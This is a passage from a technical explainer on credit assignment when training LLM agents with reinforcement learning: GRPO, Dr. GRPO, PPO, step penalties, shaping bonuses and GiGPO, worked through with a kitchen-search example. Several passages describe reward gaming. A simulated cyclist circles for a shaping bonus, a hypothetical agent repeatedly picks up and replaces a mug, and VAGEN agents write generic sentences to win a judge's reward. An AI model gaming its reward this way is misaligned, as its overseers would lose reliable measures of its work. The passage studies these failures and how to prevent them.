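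GRPO also assigns the wrong advantage at the end of run A. The agent is already at the table with the mug, so its chance of success is close to 1 and putting the mug down should have an advantage near zero. That action gets +1 because GRPO compares the result with the average from the *start* of the task. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that this baseline doesn't change as the agent's position changes.

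A single score gives less information about each step as the run gets longer. In Zhang's example, an agent makes one wrong tool call at turn 3, and the dozens of correct calls that follow get the same penalty as the wrong one.

There is some direct evidence that GRPO leaves in steps that agents could skip. On WebShop, Tan and colleagues found that agents trained with GRPO kept taking about 7.8 steps per run. Agents trained with a method that adjusts the credit of individual steps came down to about 5.8 and bought the right product more often. So roughly a quarter of the GRPO agents' steps weren't necessary for success, although some may have been reasonable checks rather than repeats.

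### Groups in which every run gets the same reward

Suppose all four runs in a group deliver the mug, two in 6 steps and two in 12. Every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (Software usually adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.) Training therefore gets no signal from the difference between the efficient and wasteful searches. The same happens if all four runs fail.

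Such groups become common as an agent improves. If each run succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *G* runs get the same reward with probability *p*ᴳ + (1 − *p*)ᴳ. With 16 runs per task, as in the *RAGEN* experiments, this probability is 19 percent for an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time and 85 percent for one that succeeds 99 percent of the time. Once an agent reliably solves a task in a roundabout way, the reward therefore does very little to make it solve the task more directly.

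Training on these groups can still change the model, because most training objectives also contain terms that don't depend on whether the agent succeeded. One common term keeps the model close to its original version, and another keeps its output varied. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) sorted training tasks into six sets by how much the rewards varied between runs. The task rewards' contribution to the update grew steadily with this variation, while the other terms' contribution stayed the same. On tasks with nearly uniform rewards, the updates were therefore almost entirely noise unrelated to the task.

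They connect this to *template collapse*, in which an agent's reasoning still varies between attempts at one task but hardly depends on which task it is. To measure it, they took a piece of reasoning and checked which task in the batch made that text most probable. If the reasoning responds to the task, this check should usually pick the task the reasoning was written for. With 64 tasks and fully collapsed reasoning, it would pick the right one only 1.56 percent of the time, the same as guessing at random.

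A related score had a correlation of 0.39 with final performance, while the usual measures of output variety had weak negative correlations. Training only on the tasks with the most varied rewards improved both the score and performance. That supports the explanation, though with a correlation of 0.39, other causes could still account for much of the variation in performance. This filtering also discards any group where every run succeeds, so training still can't use the difference between a run that took 6 steps and one that took 12.

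### How dividing by length softens the penalty on long failures

The original GRPO objective also averages over the tokens in each run before it averages over the runs. Each token therefore carries a weight of *A*ᵢ divided by the length of its run, so for the same *A*ᵢ, a token in a longer run carries less weight. Liu and colleagues studied this in single written answers to mathematics questions, but the arithmetic is the same for agents.

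If every step in the kitchen has the same number of tokens, each of run C's 20 steps gets a weight of −1/20, and each of run D's 5 steps gets −1/5. Each of C's pointless looks therefore gets a quarter of the per-step penalty that D gets for giving up early. The total penalty is the same for both runs, but C spreads it over more steps, so the objective favours longer runs when the agent is going to fail anyway.

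For successful runs, the effect is the opposite. Run A's steps get a weight of 1/6 and run B's get 1/12, so the short success gets twice the reinforcement per step. Dividing by length therefore happens to discourage B's extra looks somewhat. Whether it makes an agent more or less wasteful overall depends on the mix of successes and failures.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics with GRPO and with a corrected version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"). Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO prevented most of this growth and produced much shorter wrong answers, with similar accuracy. The researchers also examined five open-source implementations of PPO, an older training method. All five divided by length as GRPO does, even though PPO's formula doesn't include that step.

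Other work supports the diagnosis. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a simpler training method with the same weighting produced longer outputs when it used wrong answers as well as right ones. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones during GRPO training of Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The second result is weaker evidence because harder questions can make answers both longer and more likely to be wrong.

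Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead of the length of each run, and DAPO, another variant, divides by the total number of tokens in the group. In both, a token's weight depends on its run's advantage but no longer on the run's length. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey updated since, lists several other methods that avoid dividing by run length, including OREAL, PKPO and MDPO. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends Dr. GRPO when answers get longer without getting more accurate.

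Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to very easy and very hard tasks. If 15 of 16 runs succeed, the mean reward is 0.9375 and the standard deviation is 0.242. With the division, each success gets an advantage of +0.26 and the one failure gets −3.87. Every step in the failed run, useful or not, gets almost four times the penalty it would get in an evenly split group.

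None of these changes helps locate a wasted step. With Dr. GRPO, run C's length no longer reduces its penalty, but its three useful looks are still penalized as much as the other 17. Dr. GRPO also reinforces run B's steps exactly as much as run A's, which removes the accidental pressure towards short successes.

### How a long tail can turn good steps negative

PPO, or Proximal Policy Optimization, can do better in principle because it trains a second model to estimate the value at every step. The change in this estimate from one step to the next is a natural measure of progress. If *V*ₜ is the estimate at step *t* and *r*ₜ is the reward at that step, the change is

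δₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*V*ₜ₊₁ − *V*ₜ.

With an outcome reward, *r*ₜ is zero until the last step. The usual estimate of a step's advantage adds up all later changes, with less weight on distant ones:

*Â*ₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. When λ = 1 and γ = 1, the value estimates for later steps cancel, and *Â*ₜ equals the final reward minus *V*ₜ.

Suppose an agent starts with an estimated value of 0.2. Three good steps raise it by 0.1 each, to 0.5. The agent then gets stuck, the estimate falls by 0.05 on each of the next eight steps, to 0.1, and the run fails. With λ = 1, the first good step gets an advantage of 0 − 0.2 = −0.2, so training discourages it even though it improved the agent's position. With λ = 0.9, the later falls count for less, and the same step gets about +0.03.

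Zou and colleagues study this effect in Theorem 2 of their paper on belief deviation. Let *t*_S be the step at which the agent enters a belief trap region, where it makes no progress on average, and let *T* be the length of the run. The theorem concerns a step *t* before the trap. It makes these assumptions, besides those of the earlier theorem about belief traps:

- The only reward comes at the end, and the value estimate is right on average at the last step.
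- The value estimate lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the agent's belief in the truth, with a slope of at least κ.
- Inside the trap, that belief falls by at least ρ per step on average.

Write Δ = *t*_S − *t* for the number of steps from *t* to the trap and *L* = *T* − 1 − *t*_S for the length of the unproductive tail. When γλ is close to 1, the theorem says that the average advantage of step *t* is negative if

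κρ > Δ/*L*.

On this reading, good early steps get negative credit more easily when the tail after the trap is longer, and less easily the earlier they come before the trap.

The condition can't hold under the theorem's assumptions. Because a belief is a probability, it can't fall by more than 1 in total, so ρ*L* is at most 1. The slope κ is also at most 1, because the belief and the value estimate both lie between 0 and 1. So κρ*L* is at most 1. But the condition requires κρ*L* to be greater than Δ, and Δ is at least 1 for any step before the trap. The same problem arises for smaller values of γλ.

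The problem is a loose bound in the proof, which allows every good step to raise the value estimate by 1. In the example above, Δ is 3 and *L* is 8, so the condition would require the estimate to fall by more than 0.375 per step, or 3 in total. But the first good step gets negative credit there anyway. The sign of the credit depends on whether the estimate falls further in the tail than it rose beforehand, with later changes weighted by λ. The mechanism can occur, but the theorem doesn't give a usable test for when it does.

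The assumptions also rule out an accurate value model. Without discounting, an accurate estimate of the chance of success does not fall on average from one step to the next, because if it did, the earlier estimate would have been too high. An accurate model would lower its estimate when the agent entered the trap, then hold it steady on average. The theorem describes a value model that overestimates a stuck agent's chance of success and corrects the error only gradually, which is plausible for a model that is still learning.

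Zou and colleagues also measured the effect in failed runs of a PPO-trained agent on two tasks, one about identifying hidden logic circuits and one about film preferences. They averaged the advantage estimates over the first 500 tokens. The estimates for early tokens drifted towards negative values, and the drift was stronger when the agent could take up to 15 turns instead of 6.

The negative average is weak evidence by itself. In a failed run with γ and λ at 1, every step's advantage is the negative of its estimated value, so averaging over only failed runs almost guarantees a negative result, even with a perfect value model. The comparison between shorter and longer runs is better evidence that the tail affects the credit of earlier steps. The paper shows this comparison only as curves for small models, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

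### What happened when researchers trained on results

In the *RAGEN* experiments, Wang and colleagues trained small Qwen2.5 models on four tasks and gave each run one total score. The tasks were Bandit, where the agent chooses between two options with uncertain payoffs; Sokoban, where it pushes boxes onto targets; Frozen Lake; and WebShop. With both GRPO and PPO, results on Bandit and Sokoban improved at first and then collapsed. Both methods succeeded on WebShop, where the model was larger and did fairly well from the start.

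The researchers found that early runs on Bandit contained varied reasoning about what the names might imply, while late runs repeated the same fixed phrases and choices. They call this the *Echo Trap*. Training reinforces whatever reasoning happened to come before a reward, so the agent produces more of it, and the next round of training has fewer alternatives to compare.

The spread of rewards within a group often fell before the average reward did. On Frozen Lake with PPO, the spread dropped sharply at training update 40, while the average reward did not fall until update 90. On Sokoban, both fell at around update 10, so the spread gave no advance warning. The size of the updates jumped suddenly later in training, and the agent rarely recovered after that.

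On Frozen Lake with PPO, training only on the 75 percent of tasks with the most varied rewards extended the stable period from about 100 to 140 updates, and training only on the top half prevented the collapse. Two changes to how far each update could move the model also helped. Crude credit assignment therefore wasn't the only cause of the collapse, since changes that leave the reward alone can delay or prevent it.

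The agents also wrote less reasoning as training went on. On Sokoban, the average fell from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 updates, and some runs that earned high rewards contained incoherent or invented reasoning. Wang and colleagues suspect that a sparse, delayed reward often can't distinguish sound reasoning from lucky trial and error. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics experiments, by contrast, the text got longer, so rewarding results evidently doesn't consistently lengthen or shorten reasoning.

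Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GTR*, found a similar failure in agents that work from images. They used PPO to train the LLaVA model on household tasks in ALFWorld and on a card game where the player combines four cards to make 24. The reward depended only on the agent's actions, not on its written thoughts. In the card game, the thoughts soon became repetitive and stopped matching the cards on the table. At two later stages of training, the agent responded to different positions with the same thought, that it should add a 10 to the formula, and it added the 10 even when that was an invalid move.

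The researchers call this *thought collapse*. It occurred in models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and doubling the training from 15,000 to 30,000 steps didn't fix it. They argue that it happens because the reward doesn't evaluate the agent's thoughts, which are longer than its actions and determine them. The collapse stopped when a second model corrected the thoughts during training, which supports this explanation. But that model also supplied new information about how to play, so the improvement doesn't establish that the missing evaluation was the cause. Without those corrections, the agent didn't recover even though it received negative rewards for invalid moves, which provide more feedback than a single score at the end.

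In both failures, an agent gives the same response to different inputs. An agent whose actions no longer depend on its input seems likely to repeat an action that has just failed, but neither study counted repeated calls within a run.

### What more runs or a better value estimate can fix

GRPO's mistakes in the kitchen example came from a group of only four runs. In another group, an agent that goes back to cupboard 1 might run out of steps, and the same look would get a negative advantage. Liu and colleagues show in deriving Dr. GRPO that subtracting the group's average reward doesn't bias the update, which on average still points towards higher expected reward. The subtraction also reduces noise. Over enough varied runs, the undeserved credit cancels out, and steps that raise the chance of success get more credit than steps that lower it.

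In practice, outcome rewards do teach agents a great deal. Tan and colleagues list results for Qwen2.5-7B on two benchmarks:

| Training | ALFWorld tasks solved | WebShop tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8% | 7.8% |
| GRPO | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| PPO, with a value model | 80.4% | 68.7% |

An agent can't improve this much if its training mostly reinforces the wrong steps, so the collapses in *RAGEN* and *GTR* are a risk of outcome-only training, not its normal result.

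The number of runs needed to detect the effect of a wasted step depends heavily on how much the step lowers the chance of success. When the forgetful agent in the kitchen has 5 looks left, wasting one on an empty cupboard lowers its chance of success from 76.3 to 68.4 percent. Detecting this difference at two standard errors would take about 250 runs with the wasted look and 250 without it. With 17 looks left, the chance falls only from 99.2 to 99.0 percent, and it would take about 11,000 of each. Training can pool evidence across similar tasks, but a group of 16 runs provides almost no evidence about an effect this small.

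Estimating credit for each step is not necessarily more accurate than scoring the whole run. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the reward after a step also depends on the agent's later actions, chance events in the environment and the length of the run. If a good search comes just before a bad edit, the estimate for the search will be too low unless other runs correct it. When there is little evidence about each step, a single score for the whole run can be safer.

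More runs also won't help if the logs leave out something that influenced the agent. Suppose an agent is notified whenever a database has changed, repeats its query only then, and always succeeds. If the log records the queries and results but not the notifications, we can't tell from it whether the repeated queries made success more likely, because we don't know how the agent would have done without them. Zhang uses a similar example to prove that the same logs can be consistent with an action helping on average and with it doing harm. The cleanest remedy is to restore the environment to the moment before the step, continue once with the step and once with an alternative, and compare the results over many trials. This is feasible in a simulated kitchen but much harder on a live website.

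Even a perfect estimate would only measure a step's effect on the final reward. For the coding agent that no longer makes fatal edits, the correct advantage of rerunning the test is zero, so a better estimate would only be closer to zero. The reruns still use computing power and keep the user waiting, but neither affects the reward. To discourage such steps, developers have to change the reward, most simply by subtracting a penalty for each step, or tighten the budget until wasted steps could make the agent fail the task.

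## Charging agents for each step or repeated call

The simplest way to discourage wasted steps is to subtract a small penalty *c* from the reward for every step. For the agent without memory or a step limit, an action that leads straight back to the same state then has an advantage of −*c* instead of zero. Unlike the penalty from discounting, this one doesn't shrink when the agent is unlikely to succeed. Useful steps receive the same penalty, but a step is still worth taking if it raises the chance of success by more than *c*.

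The coding agent that reruns its test nine times out of ten would now earn more by making the correct edit immediately. With *c* = 0.01, it takes ten steps on average and earns an average reward of 0.90, compared with 0.99 for the immediate edit. Whether the agent learns from this difference depends on how well training estimates advantages.

### A cost of 0.01 in the kitchen

Here are the four kitchen runs with a cost of 0.01 per step.

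| Run | Steps | Return | GRPO advantage of every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (finds the mug directly) | 6 | 0.94 | +1.05 |
| B (finds it after six wasted looks) | 12 | 0.88 | +0.94 |
| C (circles until the budget runs out) | 20 | −0.20 | −1.14 |
| D (gives up early) | 5 | −0.05 | −0.85 |

Without the cost, the advantages were +1 and −1. Training still reinforces run B's six wasted looks, only slightly less than before. It also now penalizes continued searching more than giving up, even though both runs fail.

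A higher penalty doesn't solve this. Run B's advantage becomes negative only when the penalty exceeds 0.4 per step. But at any penalty above 0.2, an agent that gives up on its first step gets a better return than run A.

Now suppose all four runs succeed, three in 6 steps and one in 12. The returns are 0.94, 0.94, 0.94 and 0.88, and the advantages are about +0.58 for each short run and −1.73 for the long one. Training finally discourages the long run, although its six useful steps also get −1.73. Oddly, this advantage is more negative than the one for failing in the first group. Reducing the per-step penalty from 0.01 to 0.0001 would leave the advantages practically unchanged, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks along with the penalty.

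The same thing happens when every run fails. If three runs circle for 20 steps and one gives up after 5, the one that gives up gets +1.73. On tasks the agent can't yet solve, a tiny step penalty therefore strongly pushes it towards quitting.

Dropping the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, keeps the advantages in proportion to the penalty. In the group of four successes, the advantages would be +0.015 and −0.045. Another option is to normalise each part of the reward separately and take a weighted sum. With a weight of 0.1 on efficiency, the advantages in the same group would be about +0.06 and −0.17.

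*GDPO* (2026) normalises each reward separately when training small Qwen2.5 models to write tool calls, and reports better accuracy and formatting than with GRPO. This supports separate normalisation in general, but the rewards were for correct and well-formed calls, not for short runs. *Act Wisely* (2026) applies separate normalisation to tool use itself, and argues that developers can then penalise extra calls without the severe loss of accuracy that a combined reward risks.

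Separate normalisation still leaves an incentive to quit. If the efficiency score covers all four original kitchen runs, run D scores highest at +0.96, ahead of run A at +0.80.

### Charging only for some calls

A flat penalty is the same for the first look into a cupboard as for the fifth, so several groups penalize only calls that seem excessive. *ToolVision* (2026), which trains models to use image tools, allows six calls without penalty and subtracts 0.05 for each one after that. In the kitchen example, runs A and D would lose nothing, run B would lose 0.30 and run C would lose 0.70. This doesn't discourage agents from making the few calls a task needs, but it also doesn't penalize an agent that repeats itself twice in a short run. *EnvFactory* (2026) combines a penalty for long sequences of calls with rewards for matching a reference sequence and for leaving the database in the right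 final state.

*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) uses a judge model, GPT-5 Nano, to decide whether each call was necessary. A call counts as necessary if a competent model couldn't answer the question without that tool. Each unnecessary call incurs a penalty of 0.5. This targets mistakes such as searching the web to solve a mathematics problem. It would do little about loops, because the judge receives the question, the tool and the tool's input, but not the agent's earlier calls. If the first search for a fact is necessary, an identical second search should get the same verdict.

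Li, Hu and Wang (2025), in *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers*, penalize repeated calls. They train a planner, a model that chooses searches and calculations, and leave another model to write the final answer. The planner's main reward comes from a judge model that decides whether the calls covered everything needed for the answer. The researchers then subtract a fixed amount for each repeated or invalid call. A run in the wrong format gets −1.

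The baseline was a whole agent trained on a judge's verdict on its final answer. With Qwen3-8B, training the planner instead gave completeness of 82.7 percent on ordinary questions, compared with 69.6 for the baseline, and 54.5 percent on hard ones, compared with 44.4. Accuracy on a set of Chinese factual questions was 51.6 percent, compared with 45.2. The planner was trained on something close to completeness, so the gain in accuracy is more convincing.

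The experiments don't show how much the repeat penalty contributed, because Li and colleagues changed it only together with the main reward. The number of calls rose during training with two of the three training methods, which makes sense because the completeness reward favours gathering more information. The penalty may have kept the planner from adding duplicate searches, but there is no count of repeats to confirm this. Chen and colleagues also tested a penalty on looping actions as a comparison for their own training method.

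Agents can also repeat themselves in their reasoning, but a penalty for this must not apply when the reasoning repeats because the situation hasn't changed. In *VAGEN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained image-based agents to describe the current state and predict the next one. A judge model rewarded accurate descriptions and predictions, but some agents learned to write generic sentences that earned the reward in almost any state.

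To discourage this, the researchers converted the agent's text into a structured list of facts and compared it with the true state using an F1 score, which is 1 when the agent lists every relevant fact and nothing false. They also kept a running record of the agent's most frequent sentences. In Sokoban, a response lost 0.1 only if it both matched one of those sentences and had an F1 score below 0.7, so an agent could repeat a correct description without penalty.

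The penalty in *VAGEN* is sensible, but it depends on software that knows the true state. It targets stock phrases that recur across training, not repeated calls within one run. The full method raised success on Sokoban from 61 to 79 percent, but it also changed the rewards and the credit assignment, so the result doesn't show how much the penalty contributed.

### Rewarding short runs only when they succeed

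A reward for efficiency can avoid favouring early failure if it applies only to correct runs. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, multiply the reward for a correct answer by a factor that falls with the number of tool calls. A wrong answer earns nothing however few calls the agent made. In the version for PPO, the factor for *m* calls is

cos(*m*π / (2*m* + *c*)),

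where *c* is now a constant that controls how fast the factor falls. It is 1 for no calls and approaches 0 as calls increase. With *c* = 10, a correct run with 6 calls earns 0.65 and one with 12 calls earns 0.45, a much wider gap than the 0.94 and 0.88 under the flat cost.

The version for GRPO estimates the minimum number of calls needed as the fewest used by any correct run, and compares each run with that number. This can reward luck. If one run happens to open cupboard 3 first and delivers the mug in 4 steps, run A's two sensible looks into other cupboards count as excess.

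With Qwen2.5 models that could search or run code, the method cut tool calls by up to 68.3 percent, with accuracy that the paper describes as comparable. It also raised "tool productivity", the number of correct answers divided by the number of tool calls, by up to 215.4 percent. Productivity can rise even when an agent gives fewer correct answers. For example, an agent that goes from 60 correct answers with 200 calls to 50 correct answers with 50 calls raises its productivity from 0.3 to 1.0. Much of the method's aim was also to stop models from looking up things they could work out themselves, so a large drop in calls doesn't necessarily mean fewer loops.

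*AdaTIR* (2026) found a less favourable trade-off when it tested the method on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, including a 14.2 percent drop in exact-match accuracy. It reports that its own method, which adjusts the pressure to the difficulty of the question, cut calls by 44.4 percent on the 2024 AIME problems and raised accuracy by 6.6 points. Its test of the rival method did not use the original code and allowed only one tool call per question, so the result is evidence about when a model should use a tool at all, but not about repeated calls.

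Wen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *MetaCtrl*, separate correctness from efficiency more strictly. They train a small controller that watches another model's reasoning and, at the end of a paragraph, can let it continue, tell it to be brief, tell it to skip ahead or tell it to finish. The length *L*ᵢ is the amount of text the reasoning model writes. For a correct run, the efficiency score is

*e*ᵢ = (*L*_max − *L*ᵢ) / (*L*_max − *L*_min),

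where the longest and shortest lengths come from the correct runs in the group. A correct run earns a base reward plus a bonus proportional to *e*ᵢ. Every wrong run gets the same negative reward, whatever its length. The training method is GRPO without the division by the standard deviation.

Suppose we apply this to the kitchen, with steps as the length, a base reward of 1, a maximum bonus of 0.2 and a reward of −1 for failure. Runs A and B earn 1.2 and 1.0, and their advantages are +1.15 and +0.95, so training still reinforces B's wasted looks. Runs C and D both get −1.05, so giving up early no longer scores higher. In the group with three 6-step successes and one of 12 steps, the advantages are +0.05 and −0.15. A group in which every run fails gives no signal. One weakness is that the score depends only on where a run falls in the group's range, so if the longest run took 7 steps instead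 of 12, it would still get −0.15.

With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the controller shortened the reasoning by 53.3 percent and raised average accuracy by 4.7 points. It also worked on models it hadn't been trained with, though less evenly. With the 32-billion-parameter version, it shortened the reasoning by 45.6 percent on four benchmarks, but average accuracy fell from 62.3 to 62.1 percent, and accuracy on AIME fell from 60.0 to 56.7 percent. These are good results for shortening written reasoning, but the controller didn't manage tool calls, where stopping early can leave an agent without a fact it needs.

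### How a bonus for progress can create a cycle

A developer could reward an agent whenever it seems to get closer to the goal, instead of penalizing waste. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) tried this in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, with a simulated cyclist that had to balance and ride to a goal. In early experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles around the starting point, because it earned rewards on the half of each circle that headed towards the goal and lost nothing on the other half.

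The same mistake is easy to make in the kitchen task. Suppose the agent gets a bonus of 0.1 each time it takes the mug out of the cupboard, as well as 1 for delivering it. Run A now earns 1.1. An agent that finds the mug at step 3 can take it at step 4, put it back at step 5, and keep alternating until it takes the mug for the eighth time at step 18. If it then walks to the table and puts the mug down at step 20, it earns 1.8. The run counts as a success, so a developer who checks only the success rate wouldn't notice the problem.

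Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a form of bonus that avoids this, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The developer gives each state a number Φ(*s*), called a *potential*, that is higher for states closer to the goal. (Zou and colleagues' potential measured distance from the truth, so there lower was better.) For a step from *s* to *s*′, the bonus is

*F*(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

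Without discounting, this is the change in potential, so the agent gives back the bonus when it loses the progress. Around a cycle that starts and ends in *s*₀, with other states *s*₁ to *s*ₙ₋₁ in between, the bonuses add up to

[Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + [Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … + [Φ(*s*₀) − Φ(*s*ₙ₋₁)] = 0.

Each potential is added once and subtracted once. If holding the mug has a potential of 0.1 and not holding it has a potential of 0, taking the mug adds 0.1 to the reward and putting it back subtracts 0.1. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a bonus of this form never changes which policies are optimal, and that no other form can guarantee this for every environment.

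Because of this guarantee, if the original reward doesn't distinguish between delivering the mug in 6 steps and in 12, the new reward won't either. A potential-based bonus stops an agent from gaining reward by going through a cycle but doesn't penalize it for doing so, so the developer still needs a step penalty or a tight budget.

The bonus also does nothing if the training method uses only each run's total reward. When the potential is zero at the end of every run, the bonuses over a whole run add up to −Φ(*s*₀), whatever steps the agent took. All the runs in a GRPO group start from the same state, so they get the same constant, and subtracting the group's average removes it. The bonus can speed up learning only if training uses it to give different steps different credit.

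### Agents that stop too soon

A step penalty is meant for agents that do too much, but many do too little. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied tasks where an agent gathers evidence and decides when to answer. In one task, the agent lifts cups to find a red cylinder. If it has lifted two of four cups without finding the cylinder, either remaining cup could hide it, so the agent should lift another, but the models often guessed instead.

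The researchers tested three small models that work from images, each with 4 or 8 billion parameters, on three benchmarks. HiddenGames contains puzzles such as Minesweeper. In Pro-Worlds, the agent moves a small window over a larger picture and has to identify what the picture shows. In RoboQuest, it searches for and tests objects in simulated kitchens. For HiddenGames and Pro-Worlds, software could calculate the exact probability of each answer given what the agent had seen. The agent's answer counted as premature if no answer had reached a probability of 95 percent. In RoboQuest, it was premature if the agent hadn't yet met all the task's requirements for evidence.

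Before any training, 76 to 87 percent of the models' answers were premature. The agents saw all their earlier actions and observations, so forgetting wasn't the cause. When the researchers made the models list the answers that were still possible, the models often listed several and then picked one anyway, so they didn't always think they had finished.

On average, accuracy fell by 1.0 point after training on outcome rewards with GRPO and by 5.1 points with PPO. A lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer based on evidence. The reward for a correct answer also fell with time, which favours guessing early, but the study didn't test how much this mattered.

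In Pro-Worlds, a step penalty could make things worse. Most of its games have eight possible answers, so an immediate guess is right about 12.5 percent of the time. The best-trained version of Qwen3.5-4B was right 32.1 percent of the time after an average of 29.3 moves. With a penalty of 0.01 per move, its average return would be 0.321 − 0.293 = 0.028, compared with about 0.125 for guessing immediately. A penalty that hardly affected the kitchen runs would therefore make blind guessing the better policy for this agent. An ideal player always wins and needs 14.7 moves on average, so its return from searching would be 0.853, and searching would still be worthwhile.

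Sin and colleagues' own method bases the reward for continuing or stopping on the evidence. At each turn, an ideal "teacher" program computes which answers are still possible and which actions are worthwhile, given the turns that could follow. The agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability the teacher assigns to the agent's action. In the cups example, lifting either remaining cup scores 0.00, and guessing scores −7.42 even if the guess is right. Training then compares several possible next turns from the same history.

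Premature answers fell to between 44 and 46 percent, and accuracy rose by 17.1 points on average, improving for every model on every benchmark. Most of the improvement came from answering later. On HiddenGames, answering with more evidence raised accuracy by 26.7 points, while slightly worse answers at the same level of evidence lowered it by 8.5 points. Training requires a simulator with known rules, but the gains carried over to the two benchmarks not used in training.

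In some of the training tasks, the reward for an uninformative step was only 0.2 to 0.5 below the reward for the best step, a small difference compared with the penalty for guessing. The trained agents took more steps, but each step was about as informative as before. They ended 19 percent of HiddenGames runs without an answer, up from 7 percent before training. Almost all of the unanswered runs were in Minesweeper. In 44 of one model's 81 unanswered Minesweeper runs, the last ten turns added no evidence.

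The researchers also tried a version in which the teacher rejected steps that added no evidence. With Qwen3.5-4B, the share of steps that added evidence rose from 21.2 to 28.0 percent on the HiddenGames tasks that end in an answer. On the two benchmarks outside training, the share barely changed, going from 5.1 to 5.0 percent on Pro-Worlds and from 21.3 to 21.9 percent on RoboQuest. The agent therefore learned to waste fewer steps only in the kinds of games it had practised.

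## Scoring individual steps during training

GRPO spreads even a penalty for a single repeated call over every step of the run. The obvious alternative is to score each step separately and train on those scores. This could correct many steps that get the wrong credit from the run's outcome. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (2026) reports that, early in training on ALFWorld, 65.3 percent of the steps in successful runs made no progress, while 22.0 percent of the steps in failed runs made progress.

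### Comparing actions taken from the same state

Restarting the environment before every step to try out alternatives would take an enormous number of extra runs. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO, a method that needs fewer runs. Runs of the same task start from the same state and keep passing through the same later states, often because the agent is looping. GiGPO treats each distinct state as an *anchor*, gathers every action the agent took there in any of the runs, and compares what followed.

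What followed is the *discounted return*, the sum of the later rewards after discounting by γ:

*R*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

With a single reward of 1 at step *T*, this is γ to the power *T* − *t*, or 0 if the run fails. The step's own advantage is

*A*_step = (*R*ₜ − mean return of the actions at that anchor) / *F*,

where *F* is either the standard deviation of those returns or simply 1. Training then uses

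*A* = *A*_run + ω*A*_step,

where *A*_run is the usual GRPO advantage of the whole run. Feng and colleagues set ω to 1.

In a WebShop example, an agent on a page of search results clicks the second item, which is wrong. It goes back, clicks the first item and buys the right product. In another run, it clicks "Next Page" from the same results and never finds the product. All three clicks started from the same page, so they form a group. The click on the first item scores highest. The click on the second item scores a little lower because the reward came later, and "Next Page" scores lowest because its return is zero.

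The gains over GRPO were large for small Qwen2.5 models. These are the shares of tasks solved, averaged over three training runs:

| Model and benchmark | GRPO | GiGPO, *F* = standard deviation | GiGPO, *F* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, ALFWorld | 72.8% | 86.7% | 86.1% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, WebShop | 56.8% | 65.0% | 67.4% |
| 7 billion parameters, ALFWorld | 77.6% | 90.8% | 90.2% |
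| 7 billion parameters, WebShop | 66.1% | 72.8% | 75.2% |

The extra calculation took about half a second of each six-minute training iteration. Removing either the run-level or the step-level advantage made results clearly worse, so the step-level comparison helps but can't replace the run-level one.

The group sizes also roughly show how often the agent looped. Each task had eight runs, so an anchor with 50 or more actions means that the agent kept returning to that state. Such anchors made up 5.6 percent of all anchors at iteration 10 and 3.1 percent at iteration 75. By iteration 140, most anchors had between six and eight actions, as expected if each run passed through the state once.

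### The cupboards again

The four kitchen runs show what the comparison can and can't separate. Suppose we group steps by what the agent has seen so far. The group where it has seen only that cupboards 1 and 2 are empty contains ten steps: the third look in runs A, C and D, and seven looks in run B. With γ = 0.99 and *F* as the standard deviation, these steps get the following scores.

| Step | Discounted return | Step advantage | Total advantage |
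|---|---|---|---|
| A looks into cupboard 3 | 0.970 | +0.57 | +1.57 |
| B goes back to cupboard 1 (first repeat) | 0.914 | +0.42 | +1.42 |
| B looks into cupboard 2 (last repeat) | 0.961 | +0.54 | +1.54 |
| B looks into cupboard 3 | 0.970 | +0.57 | +1.57 |
| C and D look into cupboard 4 | 0 | −2.00 | −3.00 |

GiGPO ranks every repeat below the look that finds the mug, which GRPO can't do. But it still reinforces all six repeats and ranks them far above the sensible look into cupboard 4, which gets −3 instead of GRPO's −1. Run C's 17 pointless looks all fall into a later group where every return is zero, so their step advantage is zero and they keep GRPO's −1. GiGPO therefore penalizes the look into cupboard 4, the only useful choice in that part of the run, three times as heavily as each pointless look that followed.

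This is partly due to the small sample. An agent that looked into cupboard 4 and then cupboard 3 would succeed in 7 steps. Its look into cupboard 4 would have a return of 0.961, the same as B's last repeat, because each adds one step. More runs of this task won't separate the two returns, because the mug is always in cupboard 3. The agent has to practise on other tasks, where the mug is sometimes in an unopened cupboard but never in one the agent has just seen empty.

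GiGPO does better when every run succeeds, a case where GRPO has no signal. With three runs like A and one like B, B's first repeat gets an advantage of −1.79 and the look into cupboard 3 gets +0.97. B's last repeat still gets +0.50 because it is close to the end. These differences all come from discounting, since with γ = 1 every return would be 1 and the group would give no signal. Their size also depends on dividing by the standard deviation. With *F* = 1 instead, the first repeat would get only −0.04.

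### What counts as the same state

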